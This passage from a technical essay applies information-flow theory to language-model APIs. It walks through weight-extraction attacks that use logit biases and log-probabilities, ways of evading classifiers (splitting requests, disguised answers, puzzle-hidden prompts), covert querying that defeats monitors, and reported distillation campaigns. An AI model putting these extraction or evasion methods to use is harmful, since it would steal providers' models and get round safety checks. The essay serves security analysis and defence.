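| Tool results | Add text from the web or from outside code | For the weights, no more than the prompt does; for the rest of the context, a stranger's influence over what gets out |

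Some of these concessions are larger than they look. For example, endorsing the seed moves the random numbers from r to e, so the user can hold them fixed and see exactly how a small change to the prompt affects the output. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeatability, which makes this concession smaller in practice but doesn't remove it.

Token biases let a user measure the gap between two tokens' scores. At temperature 0, the user can raise the bias on a lower-scoring token until the model outputs it instead of the top token, and the bias needed equals the gap. Requested probabilities reveal such gaps directly, and the weight-stealing attack described earlier used both fields together. OpenAI's reference still lists both.

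The model field raises the same problem as the seller's program, with two sets of weights in place of y and y′. If the provider endorses every string in this field and the server can load unreleased models, the provider has permitted customers to buy access to those models too. The provider should therefore endorse only the model names on an approved list.

How much more a system permits by endorsing files and tool results as well as the prompt depends on the secret. If the secret is the weights, endorsing these fields adds almost nothing, because the user could have typed the same text into the prompt. It adds a great deal if the secret is the context data. For example, if the model reads a web page while it also holds a customer's contract, endorsing web results means accepting that the page's author has some influence over what the model does with the contract.

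Several fields refer to text held elsewhere. OpenAI lets a request name an earlier response to continue from, or a stored prompt template and its variables. The user knows the identifier but might not be allowed to read the text it refers to.

### Text that the sender could not read

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017), show that endorsing such text is dangerous. Their first example is a password checker:

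`g := endorse(guess); result := (g = password); return declassify(result)`

Suppose a programmer gives the guess the seemingly cautious label of secret and untrusted. Data can always move to a more restricted label, so faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can pass *the password itself* as the guess. The checker then compares the password with itself and returns "true", and the attacker logs in without knowing the password. Earlier type systems accept every step of this attack.

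The second example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice sends a sealed bid to an auctioneer whom both bidders trust. The auctioneer endorses the bid and broadcasts it, still sealed. Bob can't read it, but he can construct a new sealed bid that equals Alice's plus one. The auctioneer endorses that too and opens both, so Bob always wins by the smallest possible margin. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if someone can change an encrypted message in this way without reading it.

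In both cases the trusted party endorsed something that its supplier could not have read. Transparent endorsement prevents this by letting a program endorse an input only if whoever provided it was allowed to read everything in it. The auctioneer must then refuse Bob's bid, because it contains Alice's. The password checker must label each guess as readable by the guesser, and the compiler then won't let the password flow into a guess.

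The formal definition mirrors that of robustness. Lecture notes by Eilers, Matache and Rehman (2019), in *Security-Typed Languages*, arrange both definitions in a square of four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two untrusted inputs. In the square for the auction below, the secret is Alice's bid, the untrusted input is Bob's method of bidding, and the entries are the bids that the auctioneer endorses for Bob.

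| | Bob bids 11 | Bob bids Alice's bid plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice bids 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Alice bids 20 | 11 | 21 |

Transparent endorsement compares runs along each row. If two untrusted inputs lead to the same trusted results under one secret, they must do so under every other secret. Bob's two methods agree in the first row and differ in the second, so the auction fails. Robust declassification compares runs down each column, in terms of what the public sees. A program satisfies nonmalleable information flow if it meets both requirements. (The definition disregards inputs that make the comparison pointless, such as an attack that offers two identical options and so learns nothing from which one the program picks.)

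The resulting rule in the simple lattice is that a program may not endorse or release data that is both secret from the attacker and influenced by the attacker. It may release secret data that is trusted, and it may endorse untrusted data that is public. The rule rejects `endorse(u < h)`, which compares the attacker's number with the secret, and therefore also rejects the API that endorsed its own output. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that their type system enforces the condition for every program it accepts. They also built the rules into a Haskell library and used it for the login check of a small memo-sharing website.

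### Prompts with several authors

The text that reaches a model is often the work of several people. A developer writes a system prompt, which OpenAI describes as a message inserted into the model's context, and the user's question follows it. If the server joins the two and endorses the result, it endorses a text that the user influenced and can't fully read. The server should endorse the user's part first and leave the system prompt s with its own label, secret from the user and trusted:

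`x := endorse(user_text); output := declassify(f(W, s, x))`

This program satisfies nonmalleable information flow but does not keep s secret. The user may learn everything that f(W, s, x) reveals for any x, including s itself if the model repeats it on request. Separating the parts shows that the last line releases information about s as well as W. A developer who considers s secret has to decide whether to allow that.

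A server that expands file references can repeat the password checker's mistake. Suppose a user writes "Summarise file 17", and the server replaces the reference with the file's text before endorsing the whole message. If file 17 belongs to another customer, the server has treated that customer's words as the user's own, and the user gets a summary of a document they weren't allowed to open. Transparent endorsement forbids the server to endorse the expanded text. It may endorse the number 17, which the user could read. But the number determines which secret the server releases, as the buyer's x did, so the server must still check who owns the file.

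A transparent endorsement can still be unwise. Suppose Alice's assistant reads an email from Bob while it has access to her other messages. Bob wrote the email and can read all of it, so endorsing it is transparent. But the endorsement lets Bob influence what the assistant does with Alice's other messages, and if the assistant can reply to him, he may learn what is in them.

Such a case needs labels that name people, because "trusted" and "secret" mean different things to Alice, Bob and the company running the model. Chong and Myers developed robustness for this situation, in which each person may regard everyone else as a possible attacker. In their example, a series of ten auctions, Alice wants to be sure that Bob can't make the program open her bid before he has made his own, or put her bid for the next auction in place of her current one. Bob wants the same assurance about Alice, and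 both may worry about the auctioneer. For a model API, the designer would have to repeat the test for each party whose secrets are in the context.

### Questions that build on earlier answers

When a user reads one answer and then writes the next prompt, the secret weights influence that prompt through the answer. Transparent endorsement allows this because the server had already released the answer, so the user could read everything that went into the new prompt. Bob's bid was different because it depended on a number that nobody had shown him.

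Cecchetti and colleagues build this into the definition, which compares partial runs of the program. The robustness half compares only partial runs that agree on the values endorsed so far, and the transparency half only those that agree on the public results so far. Information the program has already released or endorsed may therefore influence later releases, as it should in Battleship, where a player who hits a ship aims next at a neighbouring square.

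The permission helps an attacker. The miniature API answers whether u is less than a secret h from 1 to 1024. A user who has to write all the questions in advance needs 1,023 of them to be sure of finding h, because each neighbouring pair of values needs its own question. For example, only u = 500 distinguishes 500 from 501. A user who adapts each question to the earlier answers can halve the range each time and needs only ten. Both users satisfy nonmalleable information flow and learn the whole secret.

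### Answers that never arrive

The 2017 definition applies to programs that always finish. Cecchetti extended it in 2025 to cover information leaked by whether a program keeps making progress. In the motivating example, a phone app shows nearby attractions on a map. An outside company supplies the code that draws the map. That code is allowed to send the company's server the user's region but not the exact location. The phone may hang because of a poor signal, which reveals a little about where the user is. The company's code can also hang on purpose when the user is at a certain address, and the company learns this when requests stop arriving.

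A condition that ignores progress permits the deliberate leak. Forbidding all leaks through progress breaks the app, because it also forbids the harmless leak. Cecchetti lets the programmer mark places where the program may reveal that it has got past a certain step. At those places, attackers must not influence what the program reveals by continuing or hanging, and secrets must not influence the attacker's control over whether it continues. Cecchetti calls this combination nonmalleable progress leakage. An efficient procedure finds the smallest set of marks that works, if there is one, so the programmer need not place them by hand.

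A plain model API with a limit on answer length carries little of this risk, since every answer ends. If the answer's length depends on the prompt, the provider accepted that leak by endorsing the prompt. The risk is greater when the model calls outside code. Suppose a service passes a private document to a tool that a stranger wrote, and blocks the tool from sending anything out. The tool can still loop forever whenever the document mentions a merger. If the stranger can see that the service has stopped making requests, they learn that the document mentions one, even though no message said so. Nonmalleable progress leakage rules this out, because the stranger's code determined what an observer could learn from the service stopping. A time limit on the tool helps only if the service then behaves the same way whether or not the limit expired. The definition covers which events an observer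 sees but not how long they take, so it would not rule out a tool that merely slows down for certain documents.

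## Accepting only prompts that pass a check

A server can test each prompt and endorse only those that pass, as many programs do with other untrusted input. For example, a website may require a user's old password before setting a new one. Askarov and Myers gave the first formal account of this pattern, which they call checked endorsement. It has the form `endorse(x) if test then A else B`. If x passes the test, the program treats it as trusted while running A. If it fails, x stays untrusted and the program runs B.

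Their embargo server, which trusted the requester's word about the time, shows the benefit. The repaired version first compares the claimed time with its own clock:

`endorse(req_time) if req_time <= now then`
`(if req_time >= embargo_time then return declassify(new_data) else return old_data)`
`else return old_data`

The new data now goes out only if the claimed time lies between the end of the embargo and the present, so it can't go out before the embargo ends. The requester can still claim a time before the embargo's end, but they will get only the old data.

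The repair depends on `now` coming from the server. If the requester could set it too, they could send two matching false times. The typing rule for checked endorsement therefore requires everything in the test to be trusted already, except the listed variables, which it treats as trusted while the compiler examines the test.

Askarov and Myers illustrate the rule with a program that breaks it. The attacker controls both u and u′:

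`[•]; endorse(u) if u = u' then low := u < h else skip`

Suppose h is 7. An attacker who sets u to 5 and u′ to 0 fails the test and learns nothing. One who sets both to 5 passes and gets the answer "yes". The condition for checked endorsement sets an attack aside only if it supplies a different value for u and at least one of the two values passes. Both attacks set u to 5, so both count, and only one leads to a release. The program fails the condition because the unendorsed u′ determines whether the release happens. A model API would have the same fault if it relaxed its filter for "verified researchers" and read that status from an unverified field in the request.

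If two prompts both fail the check, the definition excludes neither, so the server's handling of rejected prompts must meet the full condition. A server breaks the condition if it passes a rejected prompt to the model and asks for a polite refusal, because the refusal then depends on the weights and on text that nobody endorsed. Returning a fixed refusal message avoids this problem.

A test that reads the secret can itself leak information about it. If the miniature API refused every u within 10 of h, each refusal would reveal roughly where h is. The type system does not allow a declassification inside a branch that depends on a secret, so the programmer has to declassify the test's result explicitly, as a login program does when it reveals whether a password matched.

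### What the accepted prompts reveal together

The miniature API answers whether u is less than a secret h from 1 to 1024, and a user who may send any u can find h in ten questions. Now let the server accept only multiples of 64:

`[•]; endorse(u) if u mod 64 = 0 then answer := declassify(u < h) else skip`

The accepted questions divide the candidates into 16 blocks, 1–64, 65–128 and so on up to 961–1024. Every accepted question has the same answer for any two numbers in the same block. If h is 500, the user can ask about 512, 256, 384 and 448 and learn that h is between 449 and 512. No further accepted question can narrow this range, so 64 candidates remain.

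Other checks on the same API protect much less:

| Accepted values of u | Groups the user can tell apart | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 1 |
| All except 500 | 1,023 | 2 |
| Odd numbers only | 513 | 2 |
| Multiples of 64 only | 16 | 64 |

The check for odd numbers rejects half of all questions, yet a user can still narrow h down to at most two candidates. The share of prompts a check rejects is therefore a poor measure of what it protects. Looking at prompts one at a time doesn't help either, because each answer in this example reveals at most one yes-or-no fact, whichever check is used.

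For a model with weights W and a set A of accepted prompts, the most a user can do is narrow the candidates to

{W′ : f(W′, p) = f(W, p) for every p in A}.

A check limits the total release only if all the accepted prompts together reveal little. The information-flow condition does not require this. It restricts who can influence the check, and a check that accepts every prompt satisfies it.

For some fields of a request, a provider can write a test as simple as "multiple of 64". It could reject any request that sets token biases and also requests log-probabilities, the combination used in the cheap attack on OpenAI's older models, and anyone could tell from that rule which requests are still allowed. Nobody has a comparable rule for the text of a prompt, so providers use classifiers, which are models trained to sort acceptable text from unacceptable text.

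### Classifiers as the check

Anthropic has published detailed figures for classifiers of this kind. Its classifiers detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their error rates don't directly measure how well a check would catch prompts that extract weights. They do show how accurate a well-funded learned check can be.

The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The developers wrote a "constitution", a description of harmful and permissible content, and generated training examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes later versions, reports that the first version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

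Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. To save money, they put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed internally.

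Paid attackers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
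| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large and the refusal rates are low. The final system's false-alarm rate is at most one request in 2,000, since some of the requests it refused may have been harmful. However, finding only one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break. If the final system were only as strong as the one before it, we would expect about 1.7 such attacks, and would find one or none about half the time.

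In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got past the final system on all eight questions. Nobody in the programme found one against the system with two classifiers in sequence either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. How often such attacks are found therefore depends partly on who looks for them.

### What changes when the check is a learned model

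A learned check can satisfy the typing rule. Its parameters are trusted (if we again ignore who wrote its training text), it reads only the endorsed prompt, and the attacker cannot alter it. But nobody can describe the set A of prompts it accepts, which is determined by several billion parameters. We could prove that 64 candidates remain in the miniature API because we knew exactly which questions the server would answer.

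An error rate doesn't fill this gap, because it is an average over a particular sample, whereas an attacker searches for the exceptions and can reuse any that work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues on these grounds that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and put the security rules in a small trusted program outside it. That program should test inputs against explicit criteria and reject any that fail. The paper is about AI agents that take actions. Based on a long record of broken defences, it conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This still leaves room for learned checks as an extra layer.

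The probe reads the guarded model's internal numbers, so its verdict depends on the secret weights, as does the verdict of any classifier that reads the answer. Each refusal therefore reveals something about the weights, as it did when the miniature API refused values near h. The amount is probably tiny, but the provider should define the released function to include the refusals, so that the condition covers everything the user sees.

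### Limits on filters

Cryptographers have asked whether better filters could remove these doubts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no prompt filter that uses little compute can work.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, unavoidable series of computations to solve. The attacker hides a forbidden request inside a puzzle, then uses the puzzle's digits as the random numbers for sampling an innocent-looking prompt. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

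The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic. Ball and colleagues point out that a provider with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead, and in practice providers want filters that take little compute. The model is the least realistic part, because the proof constructs it for the purpose, and Ball and colleagues concede that it may behave in a contrived way. The theorem rules out a filter that is guaranteed to work for *every* model, but it doesn't show that filters fail for a particular commercial one.

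Two further results drop the limit on the filter's speed and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. But they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, through either a shared secret key or a public key. This setup is closer to a model with a planted backdoor than to an ordinary API.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters on answers. For every model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The standard of harm is also made for the proof, and the filter has no access to it. For weights, though, it is quite natural that harm may not be visible in an answer. A few thousand lists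 of token scores can reveal a layer even though one list is harmless, so inspecting a single answer cannot settle whether it contributes to a theft.

All these results concern filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe has some access, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't apply to it directly, but no theorem shows that probes succeed either.

### Limits on watching queries

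Even when individual prompts look innocent, a provider can watch for suspicious patterns across many of them. The main theoretical objection to this comes from covert learning. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of a biologist whose experiments are all public, and who wants to choose experiments from which she learns something but onlookers learn almost nothing.

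Suppose a service holds a secret string of n bits. Each query selects some positions, and the service returns whether the number of ones there is odd, but the answer is wrong about once in every √n queries. Recovering the string from *random* queries is a version of learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Someone who chooses the queries can recover the string easily, for instance by querying each position on its own several times, but a monitor would notice such queries.

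Canetti and Karchmer construct queries that let the learner recover the secret but look random to any observer with realistic computing power. More exactly, an efficient program that had seen only random examples could produce a record of queries and answers that the observer could not distinguish from the real one. They prove this for noisy parities and decision trees of moderate size, assuming learning parity with noise is hard.

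A useful monitor must let honest customers work freely and stop anyone who is copying the model. Under a stronger version of the same assumption, no efficient monitor that judges clients by their queries can be guaranteed to do both for models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute. To let honest customers work freely, the monitor has to allow the copier's queries too.

Language models are far more complicated than decision trees, and real customers do not send random strings of bits, so nobody has shown that a covert learner could copy a commercial language model in this way. The theorem mainly shows that a provider can't assume a good enough monitor exists. Even where detection is possible, a monitor has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds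 on how often a broad class of monitors can detect attacks and relates them to the rate of false alarms. It studies attacks that use repeated queries to fool a model, but a monitor for extraction would face a similar trade-off in setting its threshold.

The usual reply is that a check that attackers can evade is still useful because it can make attacks slower and less effective. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of evading the earlier classifiers also made the model's answers much less accurate. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other.

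Checks also help the provider identify attackers' accounts, because flags accumulate over many prompts. This works even if a filter misses most extraction prompts, provided that it flags them more often than ordinary ones. Suppose a filter flags one in ten extraction prompts and one in 2,000 ordinary prompts. After 1,000 prompts, an attacker's account has about 100 flags, while an honest account usually has none or one. The provider can then close the attacker's account.

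### Copying a model with ordinary prompts

Distillation makes that condition harder to rely on. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which is standard when the developer owns both. The accounts below come mostly from the companies whose models were copied or from US agencies.

In its February 2026 accusation against three Chinese competitors, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A typical prompt, which any business customer might write, told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

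Much of the evidence came from sources other than the wording of prompts. Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other request data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had publicly answered the accusations by the time of publication.

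Later figures are larger:

- In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, as 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reported.
- By September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added together.
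- Across five campaigns, the September total was nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is normal for a regular user. At the September peak the average was roughly 850, which a per-account limit could catch more easily. Spreading the traffic across accounts hides its volume, and operators can replace the accounts they lose. Anthropic described one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

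One reported method defeats any check on wording. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's article, describes developers silently sending their own customers' requests to Claude. Those prompts would be written by honest people for ordinary purposes, so the developers would not need cryptography to disguise them.

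Other campaigns used prompts that were easier to recognise as abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, reports an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models, which is the internal working that users don't normally see. The operators manipulated the models by interacting with them, without breaking into a database or defeating encryption. Ordinary customers seldom try to obtain the hidden reasoning, so a classifier can use such attempts as a sign of abuse.

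The US advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) names six companies and says that they spread requests over providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers, switching automatically when one route is blocked. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

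The companies have responded by sharing intelligence, using classifiers to detect distillation patterns, and checking identity more closely for the kinds of account that copiers exploited most often. Anthropic's February report gives no error rates for those classifiers. The much larger numbers in September suggest that the early measures did not stop the copying, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

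The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, to make them less useful for training. This conflicts with the release condition for endorsed prompts, which allows an answer to depend only on the weights, the endorsed fields and trusted random numbers. If a monitor flags one customer because other people sent similar prompts, those people have influenced that customer's answers. A provider that wants to alter answers has to include the monitor's flag among the endorsed inputs, and accept that other people's traffic can affect that flag.

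## Limiting how much any set of prompts can reveal

A provider who can't tell which prompts are dangerous can still try to limit how much all prompts together reveal. A leakage bound is an upper limit on how much an attacker can learn, whatever prompts they choose. A provider who relies on one gives up the aim of robust declassification, because the bound limits only the amount of information and the attacker may still decide which facts about the weights to collect.

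### Counting the possible answers

To measure the amount, imagine a thief who gets one guess at the secret. Before asking any questions, the thief does best to name the likeliest value. After seeing the answers, they can usually guess better. Min-entropy leakage compares the two chances:

leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing right after the answers ÷ chance before them)

In the miniature API, the secret h is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1024, so the chance of guessing it before seeing any answers is 1/1024. If the answers raise that chance to 8/1024, the leakage is 3 bits.

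Earlier work mostly used Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty and can rate an API as safer even when it makes the secret easier to guess. Suppose one API returns the remainder when h is divided by 4, and another returns h itself if h is a multiple of 8, and 0 otherwise. A thief who uses the first API guesses h correctly 4 times in 1024, and one who uses the second does so 129 times in 1024 (the 128 multiples of 8, plus one lucky guess among the rest). Shannon leakage is 2 bits for the first and about 1.4 for the second, while min-entropy leakage is 2 bits for the first and about 7 for the second.

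The basic bound says that if each answer is one of m possibilities, k answers multiply the thief's chance by at most m^k. To prove it, suppose that a thief with k questions succeeds with probability q. Now imagine a second thief who has no access to the API. The second thief follows the first one's method, but makes up each answer by picking one of the m possibilities at random. With probability 1/m^k, all the invented answers match the ones the API would have given, and the second thief then makes the same guess as the first. The second thief therefore succeeds with probability at least q/m^k. Nobody without access can do better than the best blind guess, which succeeds with some probability p. So q/m^k ≤ p, which means

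q ≤ m^k · p.

The proof does not restrict how the first thief picks questions, so it covers attackers who adapt each question to earlier answers. It also covers APIs that answer partly at random. The same argument works if the thief only has to produce a file that performs as well as the provider's model, instead of recovering the exact secret, as long as p is the chance of doing that without access.

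With three yes-or-no answers, a thief has at most an 8/1024 chance of guessing h. Halving the range each time reaches this limit, because three halvings leave 128 candidates. Nine answers give at most an even chance, and ten are enough to find h with certainty.

The limit is lower for the check that accepted only multiples of 64. That check left 16 groups of candidates, so the chance never exceeds 16/1024, however many questions the user asks.

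### What adapting the questions gains

Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, compare attackers who adapt with attackers who write all their questions in advance. They represent an attack as a tree, with a question at each node and a branch for each answer. With no limit on the number of questions, both kinds of attacker can learn the same maximum amount, which depends only on which secrets the questions can tell apart. But an attacker who doesn't adapt may need more questions to reach that maximum, by a factor of up to the number of different questions available. In the miniature API, an attacker can learn as much from ten adaptive questions as from 1,023 fixed ones.

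Boreale and Pampaloni conclude that for a system with few possible questions, such as a small database, it may be enough to test against attackers who don't adapt their questions to earlier answers. That conclusion doesn't extend to a model API, which accepts an enormous number of possible prompts. An auditor who sends a fixed list of prompts may greatly underestimate what an adaptive attacker could learn from the same number of prompts.

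They also show how to compute the best attack of a given length. For each possible first question, the method computes the most that the attacker could achieve after each answer with one fewer question, then averages over the answers. It chooses the question with the highest average. This works for small systems. They prove that the analysis is NP-hard for systems whose short descriptions generate a huge number of possible questions, a class that includes language models, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

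In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, Köpf and Basin developed a similar model for attackers who learn a device's secret key by measuring properties such as its running time. In a later article, they express the attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions. A provider would like to have that curve for a language model, because it shows whether a defence stops a leak or only slows it. A common countermeasure against timing attacks, for example, reduces the rate of leakage, but the attacker still gets the whole key eventually.

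The same tools can measure only part of the attacker's influence. Subtracting what a default question reveals from the most that any question reveals shows whether the attacker can learn more, but not whether they can choose what they learn. For the miniature API with default u = 0, the difference is 1 bit. For the version that first publishes h, it is zero, which fits the earlier finding that this version is robust. But the difference is also zero for the original version if the default is u = 512, because that question already reveals 1 bit. The user can still choose to learn a different fact.

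### The bound for a language model

Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100,000, so a 500-token answer leaks at most about 8,300 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. A model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each occupies 800 billion bits. If every setting of those bits were equally likely at the start, a thief would need at least 96 million 500-token answers to be certain of the weights.

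A real operation can exceed this number, since the five distillation campaigns described earlier drew nearly 200 million exchanges. Log-probabilities also raise the limit on how much each answer can reveal. OpenAI allows up to 20 of them per token. If the server returns all 20, and each is a 32-bit number paired with the token it describes, a 500-token answer can carry about 494,000 bits, about 60 times as much as the text alone.

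For ordinary prose, however, the bound is very loose. Most tokens in a fluent answer are predictable to anyone who has a similar model. If the attacker's own model gives the next token a probability of 0.9, the attacker learns only about 0.15 bits from seeing it. Much of the remaining surprise comes from the server's random numbers and reveals nothing about the weights. But a provider can't replace the bound with a lower average, because an attacker can choose prompts whose answers are unusually informative.

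Bits also differ greatly in value. The 43,000 bits that describe the order of the neurons in the earlier example are useless to a thief. Zhou and colleagues cite a method, LLMmap, that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy in eight interactions. Picking one version out of 42 takes fewer than 6 bits, but if a company is secretly serving a model whose weights are public, an attacker can use those few bits to identify the model and download all its weights.

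The starting chance p causes a similar problem. Nobody knows how likely a well-informed competitor is to guess the exact weights, because training data and methods make some settings far likelier than others. If the goal is only a model of similar ability, the competitor may have a fair chance of building one without any access. Multiplying even a one-in-a-thousand chance by 2⁸³⁰⁰ gives a limit far above 1, which rules out nothing, so the bound is informative mainly for exact weights.

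The number k must also include every answer that one attacker might collect across all their accounts. For a dependable total, a provider has to count the answers to all customers together, for instance with a cap on outgoing traffic.

### Learning a model from its answers

The bound doesn't show how an attacker would use a model's answers to build a copy of it, which researchers call model extraction. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites work that treats extraction as a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Attackers may try to copy the model's behaviour, recover its exact parameters or recover just one part of it.

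Copying a model's behaviour requires the least understanding of its internals. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Model Leeching, in which the attacker writes a prompt template for one task, collects answers from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and trains a much smaller model on them. *Let Them Steal* cites an experiment in which carefully selected questions produced copies that beat the original on some benchmarks. A copy can outperform the original because it combines the answers with whatever the copy's developer already had, so its quality is a poor guide to how much leaked.

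Defences against copying are hard to compare because researchers have tested them under different conditions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common benchmark with six attacks and ten defences, for APIs that return only text. Some attackers in the benchmark paraphrase the protected answers, or translate them into another language and back, before training on them. This is a sensible test because a defence that depends on subtle changes to the wording may not survive rewording.

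Recovering exact parameters works quite differently. Take the tiny network from the discussion of endorsement:

f(a) = 3·max(0, a − 1) + 5·max(0, 2a + 4)

Its graph consists of three straight pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on. Suppose an attacker knows that the network has two neurons of this kind and asks for f at six points:

| Questions | Answers | Line through the two points |
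|---|---|---|
| a = −10 and −9 | 0 and 0 | y = 0 |
| a = 0 and 0.5 | 20 and 25 | y = 10a + 20 |
| a = 5 and 6 | 82 and 95 | y = 13a + 17 |

The first two lines meet at a = −2 and the last two at a = 1, so the neurons switch on there. The slope rises by 10 at the first bend and by 3 at the second. The attacker can now write down a network that gives the same answer as the original for every a. They can't tell whether the server stores the 10 as 5 times 2 or as 10 times 1, but this makes no difference to the copy.

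Attacks on larger networks use the same idea in many dimensions. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons why these attacks did not scale to production language models. Users send tokens, so they can't change an input by a tiny amount to look for a bend. Language models also have smoother neurons, contain other kinds of components, are much larger, and return numbers with limited precision.

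### Recovering one layer

Carlini and colleagues started from the last layer, which turns h internal numbers into token scores. They needed scores for every token, but OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely, so they used token biases to recover the rest.

Suppose the top token has a score of 12 and another token has a score of 5. The attacker adds a bias of 100 to the second token, which raises its score to 105 and puts it in the top five. The API then reports log-probabilities of about 0 for that token and −93 for the original top token. Adding the bias of 100 to the difference of −93 gives 7, the true gap between the original scores. Each request can compare four tokens with the top token in this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

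The attacker repeats this for many prompts until further lists add no new directions. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, each of the first 2,048 lists added a new direction, and every later one was a combination of earlier ones, apart from rounding errors. On GPT-2 Small, the method reported 757 dimensions instead of the official 768. The researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757.

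With OpenAI's permission, they then tried five of its models.

| Model | Internal size h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

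OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores, and the number of independent directions levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only make the number look larger. They put the cost below $1,000. They also inferred about 7 billion active parameters from the width, which is more speculative because models of the same width can differ in depth.

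Finlayson and colleagues also showed that an early leak reduces the number of requests needed for later ones. Once an attacker knows the h directions, the scores of a few thousand tokens determine all the others, so a complete list of scores takes about 800 requests instead of 25,000. The attacker can publish the directions so that other people also need fewer requests. Limits on individual users don't account for this.

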